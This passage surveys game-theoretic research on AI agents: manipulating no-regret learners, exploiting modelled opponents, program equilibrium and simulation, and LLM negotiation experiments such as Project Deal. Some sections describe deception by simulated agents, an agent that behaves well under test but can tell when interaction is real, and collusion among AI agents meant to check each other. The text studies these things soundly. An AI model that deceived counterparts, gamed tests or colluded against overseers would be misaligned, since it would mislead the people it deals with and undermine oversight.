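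A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose each machine on the list defects for the first 50 rounds and treats the player's moves as true-or-false answers to 50 questions. Each machine has its own condition, such as "answer 3 is true or answer 17 is false". If the player's answers meet the condition, the machine cooperates forever after. If not, it defects forever. The player doesn't know which machine it is facing and gets no hints during those 50 rounds, so it wants answers that satisfy as many machines as possible. Each machine needs only about 100 states, but there are 2^50 sets of answers, and choosing the best set is a standard NP-hard problem. If the list is short, the player can instead keep track of all the machines together.

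Freund and colleagues prove that when the opponent is a known machine with random transitions, getting close to the best payoff against it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A player can therefore have a perfect model of its opponent and still lack the compute to exploit it.

### What a strategic player can take from a learner

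The opponent may be learning too. Many learning rules are designed to achieve "no regret". A player's regret is the total it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round against the other player's actual moves, minus the total it did earn. Under a no-regret rule, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the other player does.

A player can meet this guarantee and still play poorly. A player who always defects against tit for tat meets a defector from the second round on. Defecting was the best reply to each of those moves, so the player has no regret, yet it averages 0 when it could have averaged 2. Regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, so it leaves out the player's influence on them, which is what matters in the contract game.

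Deng, Schneider and Sivan's *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) studies how much a strategic player, the optimizer, can earn from a no-regret learner. The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, *V*, which is the most the optimizer could earn in a single round by announcing a mixed strategy and letting the learner best-respond, with ties broken in the optimizer's favour. Under mild conditions, the optimizer can average almost *V* in a long game by playing a strategy close to that one in every round, because a learner that often chose anything but the best response would build up regret.

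Sometimes the optimizer can do much better. In this game, based on an example by Deng and colleagues, the optimizer chooses the row and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Bottom against Right. But if it announces Bottom with a probability above one half, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. At one half or below, no reply gives the optimizer more than 0, so *V* is 0.

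Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far. The optimizer plays Top for the first 5,000 rounds, which brings the learner's totals to 50 for Left, 0 for Right and −5,000 for Middle. The optimizer then switches to Bottom. Left loses its lead after about 50 rounds, and Right stays ahead for the rest of the game because Middle needs 5,000 rounds to catch up. The optimizer earns 2 points in each of about 4,950 rounds, an average of 0.99 per round instead of 0. The learner ends with about 0, and no single action played in every round would have earned it more, so it has no regret.

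Several popular no-regret rules, including Multiplicative Weights, nearly always choose the action with the best record. Deng and colleagues prove that the two-phase plan works against all such rules, so the optimizer doesn't need to know which one the learner uses. They note that in 2018 Braverman and colleagues found a similar weakness in auctions, where a seller can earn more from a buyer who learns this way than the best single auction would bring in.

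A stronger requirement, no swap regret, limits the optimizer to an average of *V*. Swap regret measures how much the player would have gained by replacing one action with another wherever it occurred. In the example, replacing Right with Middle would have gained the learner about 4,950 points. The limit holds because, for each action, a learner without swap regret must have been playing close to a best response to the optimizer's average play over the rounds in which the learner chose that action. The optimizer therefore can't have earned more than about *V* per round in those rounds. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour had already shown how to turn any no-regret rule into one with no swap regret.

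Ordinary no-regret learning protects against this kind of manipulation in zero-sum games and in games where the learner has only two actions. Tests on matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma would therefore not reveal the weakness.

Later papers extended these results to more complicated games. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that an optimizer facing two learners may get less than the Stackelberg value, because no-regret learners may not reach a Nash equilibrium with each other. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that an optimizer can still secure about the Stackelberg value against learners with private information. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) defines a version of swap regret for a wider class of games. A learner without this kind of regret cannot be manipulated, and any learner whose regret of this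 kind persists would have done better without it against some optimizer.

The optimizer also needs to know the learner's payoffs, since *V* depends on the learner's best responses. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) measures the optimizer's performance by the gap between *V* and the average payoff it actually gets.

### Exploiting an opponent safely

An optimizer that knows its opponent's learning rule can plan the whole game in advance. A player that has only inferred its opponent's strategy takes a risk whenever it leaves equilibrium, as a chess player does when setting a trap for a shallow searcher. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the player models its opponent as playing rock half the time. The table gives the average payoffs of three possible replies, both if the model is right and if the opponent plays the best counter-strategy.

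| Rock, paper, scissors | Model is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 |
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

The middle strategy gets two thirds of the available gain for a third of the risk. The restricted Nash response chooses among such compromises based on the probability that the model of the opponent is right. In this example, it recommends equilibrium play if that probability is below two thirds, the middle strategy between two thirds and eight ninths, and always paper above that. Ganzfried and Sun report that earlier work on poker typically used probabilities of 0.95 or 0.99. Milec and colleagues' method of planning for a perfect opponent with some probability builds on the restricted Nash response.

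They also argue that planning for a perfect counter-strategy is too cautious when the model is only slightly wrong. If each of the opponent's true probabilities is within 0.05 of the estimate, always playing paper still earns at least 0.15 per round.

This argument doesn't cover an opponent who misleads the player on purpose. The opponent gives up nothing by playing rock in the first 12 rounds if the player is randomising evenly at that stage. Once the player switches to paper, the opponent switches to scissors. With counts of 12 for rock and 6 each for paper and scissors, the scissors count has to reach 10 before rock is clearly the player's best response, so the player loses three or four rounds first. With a hundred times as much history in the same proportions, the player would lose about 300. More data makes this kind of model's estimates more certain, and therefore slower to adjust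 when the opponent changes strategy. Ganzfried and Sun point out that an opponent can produce the same effect without planning to. A poker player who has had a run of bad cards looks cautious, and may start to bluff after realising this.

Milec and colleagues describe a method by Ganzfried and Sandholm for limiting risk in repeated games. The player keeps a running total of what it has gained from the opponent's mistakes and never risks more than that. Suppose each player in rock-paper-scissors forfeits a point if it fails to move in time, and the opponent has done so three times. The player can then always play paper for three rounds, with an expected gain of 0.75 if its model is right, or play the middle strategy for nine rounds, with an expected gain of 1.5 for the same total risk.

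Only the opponent's mistakes count towards the total, not the player's lucky wins. Suppose a player randomises evenly for one round and then plays paper whenever it has won. Against an opponent who knows this plan, it would lose a third of a point on average over the two rounds, because the opponent would answer paper with scissors and cancel every first-round win, leaving only the losses. An opponent who plays rock too often isn't making a mistake in this sense, because it does no worse on average against equilibrium play. So in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the player can't exploit anyone without risking some of its guaranteed payoff.

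### Noticing an opponent outside the model

A level-*k* player only considers opponents up to level *k* − 1, so it cannot arrive at the right description of a deeper opponent by updating its beliefs. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, looked for a way to protect the level-*k* player. They simulated a 12-round ultimatum game in which a sender offers a receiver a share of 1 unit each round, in steps of 0.1.

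The receiver is a level-1 player that believes the sender is one of three level-0 (non-strategic) types. One makes random offers, and the other two start low and raise their offers after a refusal, up to a limit. The receiver should refuse low offers from a sender that will raise them. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so it should accept whatever that sender offers.

A level-2 sender can exploit this by posing as random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the other two types would rarely make, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver soon becomes convinced that the sender is random and accepts everything. In the simulations, the sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected.

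The later low offers never change the receiver's conclusion that the sender is random. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability, so it is as likely to make twelve offers of 0.1 in a row as any other sequence of twelve. When the receiver updates, it only compares the three types in the class with each other, and the random type remains the best of them even when it describes the sender poorly.

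Alon and colleagues therefore add two checks of whether a type fits at all. After each round, the receiver simulates 200 games against each type and compares them with the real one:

- **Pattern.** It compresses the list of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. A repetitive list compresses more than a random one, so the real list should compress about as well as the simulated ones.
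- **Payoff.** The receiver's total so far should be close to its totals in the simulated games.

The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check. When no type is left, it refuses every offer for the rest of the game. These refusals hurt the receiver too, but a level-2 sender can foresee them and has a reason to avoid triggering them. In a zero-sum game, the player switches to its minimax strategy instead.

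With one pair of settings, the checks reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent. But a lower ratio doesn't always make the receiver better off. Against a sender that gains from any offer below 0.9, most settings raised the receiver's average above 0.1 per round, which the paper uses as an exploited player's payoff, and the best settings doubled it. Against a sender that gains only from offers below 0.5, the receiver usually stopped cooperating early and averaged less than 0.1. The sender also lost a lot, so the checks still worked as a deterrent.

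False alarms are a serious weakness. Even the loosest setting accepts only the middle 80 per cent of simulated results, so a random sender has roughly a one in five chance of failing any one check. There are two checks in each of 12 rounds, and a failure is permanent. Alon and colleagues report that the probability of wrongly rejecting a random sender stayed below one half at the loosest setting but rose to almost 1 at strict ones. Even with loose settings, the receiver's average against a random sender fell from the expected 0.5 to about 0.4. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a degree of confidence, which would allow a milder response than permanent refusal.

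The simulated deceiver knows how the checks work and adapts to them, varying its offers and keeping the receiver's total within the accepted range for as long as this benefits it. Each offer that looks normal reduces its gain from the deception. A sender that imitated a random one perfectly would escape detection but gain nothing from the pretence. Erratic opponents are harder to check, since almost any behaviour is normal for them.

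An alarm also doesn't show that the opponent reasons more deeply than the receiver. The receiver may have the wrong idea of how level-0 senders behave, or the sender may have made an innocent mistake. Even an unexpectedly generous sender triggers the payoff check. Alon and colleagues suggest using similar checks on the output of language models to detect attempts to manipulate users, but they tested only simulated players in small games, where the receiver had an exact program for every type it considered. For a language-model agent, someone would first have to build simulations of normal behaviour accurate enough for departures from them to be informative.

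## Simulating the opponent: what changes when an agent can be copied and run

A player that holds a copy of its opponent's program can run it on the current situation and see what it does, without having to infer anything from past moves. People can't do this to each other because they have no source code that someone else could run. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, makes this point in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Software, however, is routinely copied. Two companies may build their agents on the same language model, so each already has access to the weights (the values learned in training) behind the other's agent. One agent may also be able to read the other's prompt.

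Telling a model that its opponent is a copy of itself can change how it plays. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a repeated game in which players contribute to a shared pot. They told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. This significantly changed how much the models cooperated, even though none of them could inspect or run its opponent.

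### Two programs that run each other

In a program game, the players submit programs instead of moves, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing a move. A Nash equilibrium of this game is called a program equilibrium. The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma checks whether the opponent's code is identical to its own, cooperates if it is, and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program are in equilibrium, because if one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects. However, both programs defect if their code differs by even a single space.

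A sturdier program would look at what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. It could run the opponent's program against itself and copy the resulting move. If both players submit such a program, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends this regress with a program that has two steps:

1. With a small probability *ε*, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
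2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its move.

When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations stops at the first run that takes step 1. That run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the move of the run it started, so both players cooperate. The innermost run is an anchor, like level 0 in level-k thinking, except that the program itself specifies this anchor.

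Each run starts another with probability 1 − *ε*, so the chance of at least *n* nested runs is (1 − *ε*)^*n*. Adding these chances gives the expected number of nested runs:

(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *ε*)² + (1 − *ε*)³ + … = (1 − *ε*)/*ε*.

For *ε* = 0.05, this is 19, and about one chain in 20 reaches 58. If each run were a language-model call costing 10 cents, an average decision would cost $2.

A larger *ε* saves compute but makes the program lose more to defectors. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *p*. The program then cooperates with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*p*, and with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used so far, the opponent averages 3*ε* + (2 − 3*ε*)*p*. When *ε* is below two thirds, this average rises with *p*, so full cooperation is the opponent's best response. At *ε* = 0.05, a constant defector averages 0.15, compared with 2 for a constant cooperator, and the program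 loses an average of 0.05 to the defector. At *ε* = 0.5, the expected number of nested runs is only 1, but the program loses an average of 0.5 to a defector.

Filan objects that long chains are wasteful because the programs go back and forth without learning anything. Oesterheld replies that a program could recognise the pattern and draw the depth at random instead of running every step. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) develops another approach that replaces simulation with logic, so that a program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines how well such designs work together. For language models, simulation is more practical than proof, because it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

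Oesterheld's program doesn't extend easily to three players. If each run simulates both of the others with probability 1 − *ε*, it starts 2 − 2*ε* new runs on average. With *ε* = 0.05, that is 1.9 new runs per run, or about 600 runs in the tenth generation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. A program reads its depth from the list and passes a shortened list to the programs it runs, so each simulation is shallower than the one that started it. The programs can then sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could hold it to, whereas simulation without a shared list cannot sustain all of them.

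### Paying to simulate

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) considers games in which only one player can simulate the other, so there is no regress of players simulating each other. The player who can simulate may pay a fee *c* to learn the other's exact move, and then plays a best response to it. The other player doesn't find out whether this has happened.

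In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, the two sides split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Simulating the assistant costs Alice $7,000. Payoffs are given in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
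| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulate, then trust only a cooperator** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Bobble would defect if trusted, so Alice walks out and both get nothing. Adding that row creates an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Let *d* be the probability that Bobble defects. In thousands of dollars, simulating saves Alice an average of 100*d* compared with blind trust and costs 7, so she is indifferent when *d* = 0.07. Suppose she trusts blindly with probability *t* and otherwise simulates. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and an average of 150*t* by defecting, so it is indifferent when *t* is one sixth. Alice therefore simulates five times in six. On average she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

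If simulating costs a fee *c* below 20, Bobble defects with probability *c*/100 and Alice averages 25 − 1.25*c*. Cutting the fee from 7 to 1 raises her average to 23.75 and leaves Bobble's at 25. Alice doesn't simulate more often, because her rate of simulation only has to keep Bobble indifferent, and the fee isn't part of Bobble's payoff. Instead, Bobble defects less often. The equilibrium in which Alice walks out also remains. At a fee of 7, she gains nothing by trusting or simulating if she expects Bobble to defect at least 72 per cent of the time.

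Kovařík and colleagues consider games in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if one of them could publicly commit to a move, so the only obstacle is a lack of trust in that player. They prove that if the other player can simulate that player cheaply enough, there is an equilibrium that is better for both. In other games, cheap simulation can hurt either player or both. Suppose two partners can earn 100 each from a joint business, but one of them has to protect the money with a four-letter password. The other partner won't risk prison to guess among 456,976 passwords, but will steal the money if it can cheaply simulate the choice of password. The first partner foresees this and refuses the project, so neither earns the 100.

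### When only the richer agent can simulate

One-way simulation is a natural model of agents with unequal compute, because running a copy takes roughly as much compute as the original uses. Suppose one agent spends 10 cents on a decision and another spends $50. The second agent can spend another 10 cents to check what the first will do, but the first would need 500 times its usual budget to check the second.

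This can help the poorer agent by making its promises credible. If the poorer agent is in Bobble's position, the richer agent can check it and so has a reason to deal with it. If the richer agent is in Bobble's position and checking it costs Alice more than $20,000, she walks out and the richer agent loses the deal. The richer agent could avoid this by handing the decision to a small program that Alice can run. Auctioneers already do something similar when they publish the rule for picking a winner.

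Being simulable can even shift the gains from the stronger agent to the weaker one. In the following game from Kovařík and colleagues, the stronger agent picks the row and can simulate the other agent.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the weaker agent does better playing Left whatever the stronger agent does, so the stronger agent plays Down and gets 2. If the weaker agent knows that the stronger one will simulate it and respond to the result, the weaker agent plays Right. The stronger agent's best reply is then Up, which gives it 1 and the weaker agent 2. When simulation is free, both outcomes are equilibria, so the stronger agent may be worse off for being able to simulate, even though it doesn't have to.

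A credible promise does not help, though, if the other side's best reply is to exploit it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a richer agent that learns its opponent will cooperate still does best by defecting. One-way simulation produces cooperation there only if the richer agent has committed to copying the move it sees and the poorer agent can verify that commitment.

In zero-sum games, simulation never helps the simulated player. In matching pennies, an agent with more computing power that can run an exact copy of its opponent, including its random choices, can hold the opponent to its pure maxmin, the most it can guarantee itself without randomizing. The copy is worth up to one point per round to the simulating agent. Oesterheld gives this as the reason trading firms don't reveal how their programs work.

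### Randomness the simulator cannot reproduce

The poorer agent can defend itself by drawing its random numbers from a source that the simulator can't copy. The simulator then learns the probability of each move but not the move itself. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. A simulator that can reproduce the random draw always beats a robot that chooses each move with equal probability, while one that learns only the probabilities gains nothing. The defence also restores the poorer agent's average payoff in matching pennies to 0 and protects the password in the joint business.

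In the trust game, the same defence removes the benefit of simulation. Suppose Bobble's assistant cooperates with probability *p*, and Alice can pay a fee to find out *p* but not the draw. Once she has paid, she can't recover the fee, so she trusts the assistant if 25*p* − 100(1 − *p*) is at least zero, which means *p* is at least 0.8. Bobble then has no reason to go above 0.8, where it averages 50, compared with 25 if the assistant always cooperates. But at 0.8 Alice only breaks even on trusting, before counting the fee, so she doesn't simulate. Alice then walks out, because Bobble has no reason to cooperate with someone who trusts it without simulating. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this weaker form of simulation cannot help in any game where the simulated player sees the other's choice before acting.

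Giving Alice a secret middle option, partial trust, can help. In one example, simulating the robot carries a fee of 2. Under full trust, Alice and the robot's owner each get 20 if the robot cooperates, while Alice gets −100 and the owner 100 if it defects. Under partial trust, they each get 10 if it covers cooperation, or −25 and 25 if it defects. The robot can't tell which kind of trust it has received. If Alice simulates the robot and finds that it cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time, she switches to partial trust, which the owner wants to avoid. At 88 per cent, full trust earns her about 5.9 on average, which more than covers the fee. In equilibrium, the owner still now and then submits a robot that always defects, but both sides make a profit.

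A weaker agent therefore does best to make its promises with predictable code and to keep unpredictable randomness for its secrets.

### Language models that read and write programs

Predicting an opponent by reading its code takes less computation than running the code, if the reader can work out what the code will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84.2 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. Reasoning step by step raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

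This is a fairly easy test of opponent modelling. Tit for tat, grim trigger and always-cooperate all always cooperate with a cooperator, so a model can answer correctly even if it can't predict how any of them would respond to a defection.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play each other. Each match had ten stages, and in each stage the programs played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma or a game about collecting coins on a grid. The programs could read each other's code while playing, and between stages each agent could read the opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The programs read their opponent's code much less after the first stage. Yet GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classed only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The agents evidently did most of their opponent modelling while writing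 the code.

Some agents had instructions to deceive when it helped them, for example by writing misleading code, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. This is mildly reassuring about letting agents read each other's code, but both sides used the same model. A much stronger model might write a deceptive program that a weaker one would not recognise as deceptive.

Keeping the code secret gives only partial protection. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) tested how well twelve models could reconstruct hidden programs from their play. The 75 targets came from *CodeClash* (2025), a tournament in which language models write competing programs and by default can't see each other's code. In each of five rounds, a model watched the target play 20 opponents and could write up to five opponents of its own to provoke informative behaviour. Each reconstruction was scored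 on how far it closed the gap between a simple starting program's moves and the target's.

GPT-5 closed 72 per cent of the gap, Gemma 4 31B closed 51 per cent and GPT-oss-120b closed 34 per cent. Gemma's reconstructions cost about 6 cents per target, so even a poorly funded opponent can build a rough copy. Better players were not noticeably harder to reconstruct, but all the targets were among the strongest programs in their game, so a difference would have been hard to detect. Rahmani and colleagues also gave each model its own reconstruction of the target and asked it to write a program to beat that target. The reconstructions mostly helped the weaker models, which otherwise had trouble finding a good counter-strategy.

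### What the copy leaves out

The targets in these experiments were fixed programs of at most a few hundred lines. A language-model agent is harder to copy, because its behaviour depends on its prompt, tools and memory as well as its weights. Someone who has the weights but not the prompt must consider many possible opponents, since even the order in which a prompt lists the moves can change how a model plays. The real agent may also look up a current price or consult notes from last week's negotiation, and a copy without the same price and notes may not make the same choice.

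Sampling noise increases the number of runs needed to check an agent. Suppose an agent defects in 7 per cent of runs on a given input. Ten runs of a perfect copy will show no defection nearly half the time, and it takes 42 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The fee in the trust game would then have to cover 42 runs, and Alice would still have learned only a probability of defection.

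Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other side could also cheat by supplying fake source code or changing the code after sharing it, and that simulation works only if the agent can't distinguish it from reality. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. If both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes, the program game has the same pure equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game. An agent that behaves well on every test input but can tell when the interaction is real can make this kind of change, so the tests give its opponent no reason to trust it.

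When an agent has only partial knowledge of its opponent, a little more information can make a large difference. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma among eight short programs that received only a hint about which program they faced. A program cooperated if it was at least 80 per cent sure that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the hint removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent, every equilibrium led to mutual defection. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold depends on the eight programs and on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still prevails when the hint is highly informative, but there is no single threshold.

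Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation here as a model of collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. An overseer of such agents would want them to know less about each other, while two companies negotiating through agents might want them to know more.

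## What happens when stronger and weaker agents bargain

A company that can't inspect or run the other side's agent can still pay for a stronger agent. Suppose a seller would accept anything above $20 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $50. A sale at any price in between creates a surplus of $30, and the price determines how the two sides divide it. A stronger agent may find deals that a weaker one would miss, which creates surplus, or it may win a better price, which only moves surplus between the two sides. If the buyer's weak agent pays $45 when an equally matched agent would have paid $35, the buyer still gains $5 from the trade, but that is $10 less than it would have gained on equal terms.

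### Opus and Haiku in a second-hand market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which AI agents traded second-hand goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into the agent's prompt, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on a workplace messaging service without consulting the employees, who later exchanged the goods in person.

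Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, but participants didn't learn which market was real or how the markets differed until they had completed a survey. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

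Some people had far more attractive things to sell than others, so simply comparing Opus users with Haiku users would have been noisy. Anthropic compared each person's results across the two mixed markets, so only people whose model changed between markets affect the estimate. On average, the same person made 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku.

Anthropic compared sale prices for the same item across all four markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12.00 and the mean was $20.05, so each effect is about an eighth of the mean. In one case, a broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when the seller had Opus and $38 when the seller had Haiku.

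Anthropic assigned the models at random but had no control over which agents traded with each other. If Opus agents were better at finding people who badly wanted an item, the price figures overstate what they gained by haggling. The agents also competed for the same goods. If an Opus agent buys a lamp that a Haiku agent would otherwise have bought, the difference between them changes by two deals while the total stays the same. The extra 2.07 deals therefore don't show that a market with more Opus agents would have more trade.

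Several other differences were not statistically significant. An item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus seller, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time if the models were equally good. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated individual deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku 4.06. Among 28 people who had used both models in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku.

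Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. The participants were also volunteers from one company who traded with colleagues for small sums, and Anthropic describes the experiment as a pilot.

### Wider gaps in simulated negotiations

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated haggling over real cars, electronics and properties, using nine models with a much wider range of ability. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had a budget, and negotiations could last up to 30 rounds.

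Zhu and colleagues estimated the effect of a gap in strength by pairing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models. They used 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. Compared with sales between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, weak buyers paid about 1 to 2 per cent more and weak sellers received about 7 to 14 per cent less. The comparison leaves out negotiations that some pairings failed to close, so it excludes any losses from missed deals.

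Zhu and colleagues describe the second figure as a loss of profit, but they calculated it from the price the buyer paid. The percentage loss of profit must be larger, because the seller's costs stay the same. Suppose a product has a retail price of $100 and costs the seller $70. At the average discounts in the study, DeepSeek-R1 would sell it to another copy of itself for about $94, while GPT-3.5 would sell it to DeepSeek-R1 for about $83. The seller's profit falls by nearly half, from $24 to $13.

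The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. The discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across seller models when the buyer was GPT-3.5, but by only 2.6 points across buyer models when the seller was GPT-3.5. In Project Deal, the effects for buyers and sellers were almost equal, so this asymmetry may come from how Zhu and colleagues set up their negotiations.

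*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a 2026 Princeton thesis, examined three games: dividing a set of items, negotiating a diplomatic accord, and jointly funding public projects. It measured a model's capability by its rating on LMArena, a website where people vote on competing chatbots' answers. It compared the outcomes with a fair benchmark to judge whether the stronger agent took too much. For the first two games, the benchmark was the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. For the third, it was Lindahl cost sharing, in which participants contribute according to how much they value each project.

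More capable models generally earned more in all three games. They took more than the fair share mainly when dividing items and negotiating accords. In the funding game, when money was scarce, difficulty coordinating on the same projects held the agents back more.

A later conference version by Zhang, Chen and colleagues covers more than 5,000 games and 30 models. It reports that greater capability increased both the total surplus and the amount that stronger agents took from weaker ones, and that play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. Outcomes in the diplomatic game were more stable across capability gaps than in the other two games, so the effect of a gap depends on the type of negotiation as well as the gap's size. Another version of the abstract of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* adds that more capable models did not always do better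 when competition was intense.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a better result for both sides. For example, if a stronger agent raises the total surplus from 100 to 110 but cuts the weaker side's share from 50 to 40 per cent, the weaker side gets 44 instead of 50, which is still far better than no deal.

### When one side upgrades

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measures both the total surplus and how it is divided in the same negotiations. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in both roles. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus.

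| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

The mixed pairs agreed on a deal every time and achieved 96.8 per cent of the maximum surplus, compared with 96.1 per cent for the matched pairs. The gap in capability therefore affected how the surplus was divided but hardly changed its size. GPT-5-mini's side still gained from trading with GPT-5.2, but less than it would have with another GPT-5-mini. Its share fell from 58.1 to 47.7 per cent when it was the seller and from 41.9 to 35.2 per cent when it was the buyer.

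If companies care only about their share of the surplus, GPT-5.2 is the best response to either model in both roles, so both sides choose it. The buyer then gets 37.9 per cent of the surplus, slightly less than when both used the smaller model. The total surplus rises from 94.0 to 98.2 per cent of the maximum. Combining these averages gives the seller roughly 61 per cent of the maximum, up from 55, and the buyer 37 per cent, down from 39. In this game, the seller gets all the benefit of a mutual upgrade, and the buyer ends up slightly worse off even before either side pays for the extra computation.

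The prompts also specified how quickly each side's payoff shrank with delay. In the pairings of these two models, buyers got about 67 per cent of the surplus when sellers lost 60 per cent of their payoff each round and buyers lost 10 per cent of theirs. When Liang and Xu reversed these figures, buyers got about 26 per cent. This difference of about 40 percentage points is more than twice the 17-point difference between the two mixed pairs in the table.

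### What the stronger agent does better

A stronger agent may get a better outcome for reasons other than predicting its opponent better. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested the value of such predictions by varying the information given to two copies of the same model. The copies negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, one or both copies received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

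The informed agents identified those priorities early in their written reasoning but rarely turned them into an advantage. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one. The seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without demanding enough in return. The final terms depended much more on the first price proposed than on what each side valued. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, with a replication on DeepSeek-R1, so newer models may make better use of this information. But these results cast doubt on opponent modelling as an explanation for the gaps in the other studies.

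Weaker agents also misjudge what a deal is worth. In Project Deal, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35. Opus may have had a better idea of the ruby's value.

Weaker agents sometimes accept losing deals by mistake. Liang and Xu told agents to reject any contract that would lose them money, and had each of nine models negotiate with copies of itself. In the weakest group, 19.2 per cent of negotiations ended in a loss for one side, compared with 0.6 per cent for mid-range models and none for the most capable. Nearly all the losses came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the study not trained to reason. In 79 per cent of these cases, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from reselling the goods. A short program could catch this error by calculating the expected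 profit before the agent accepts.

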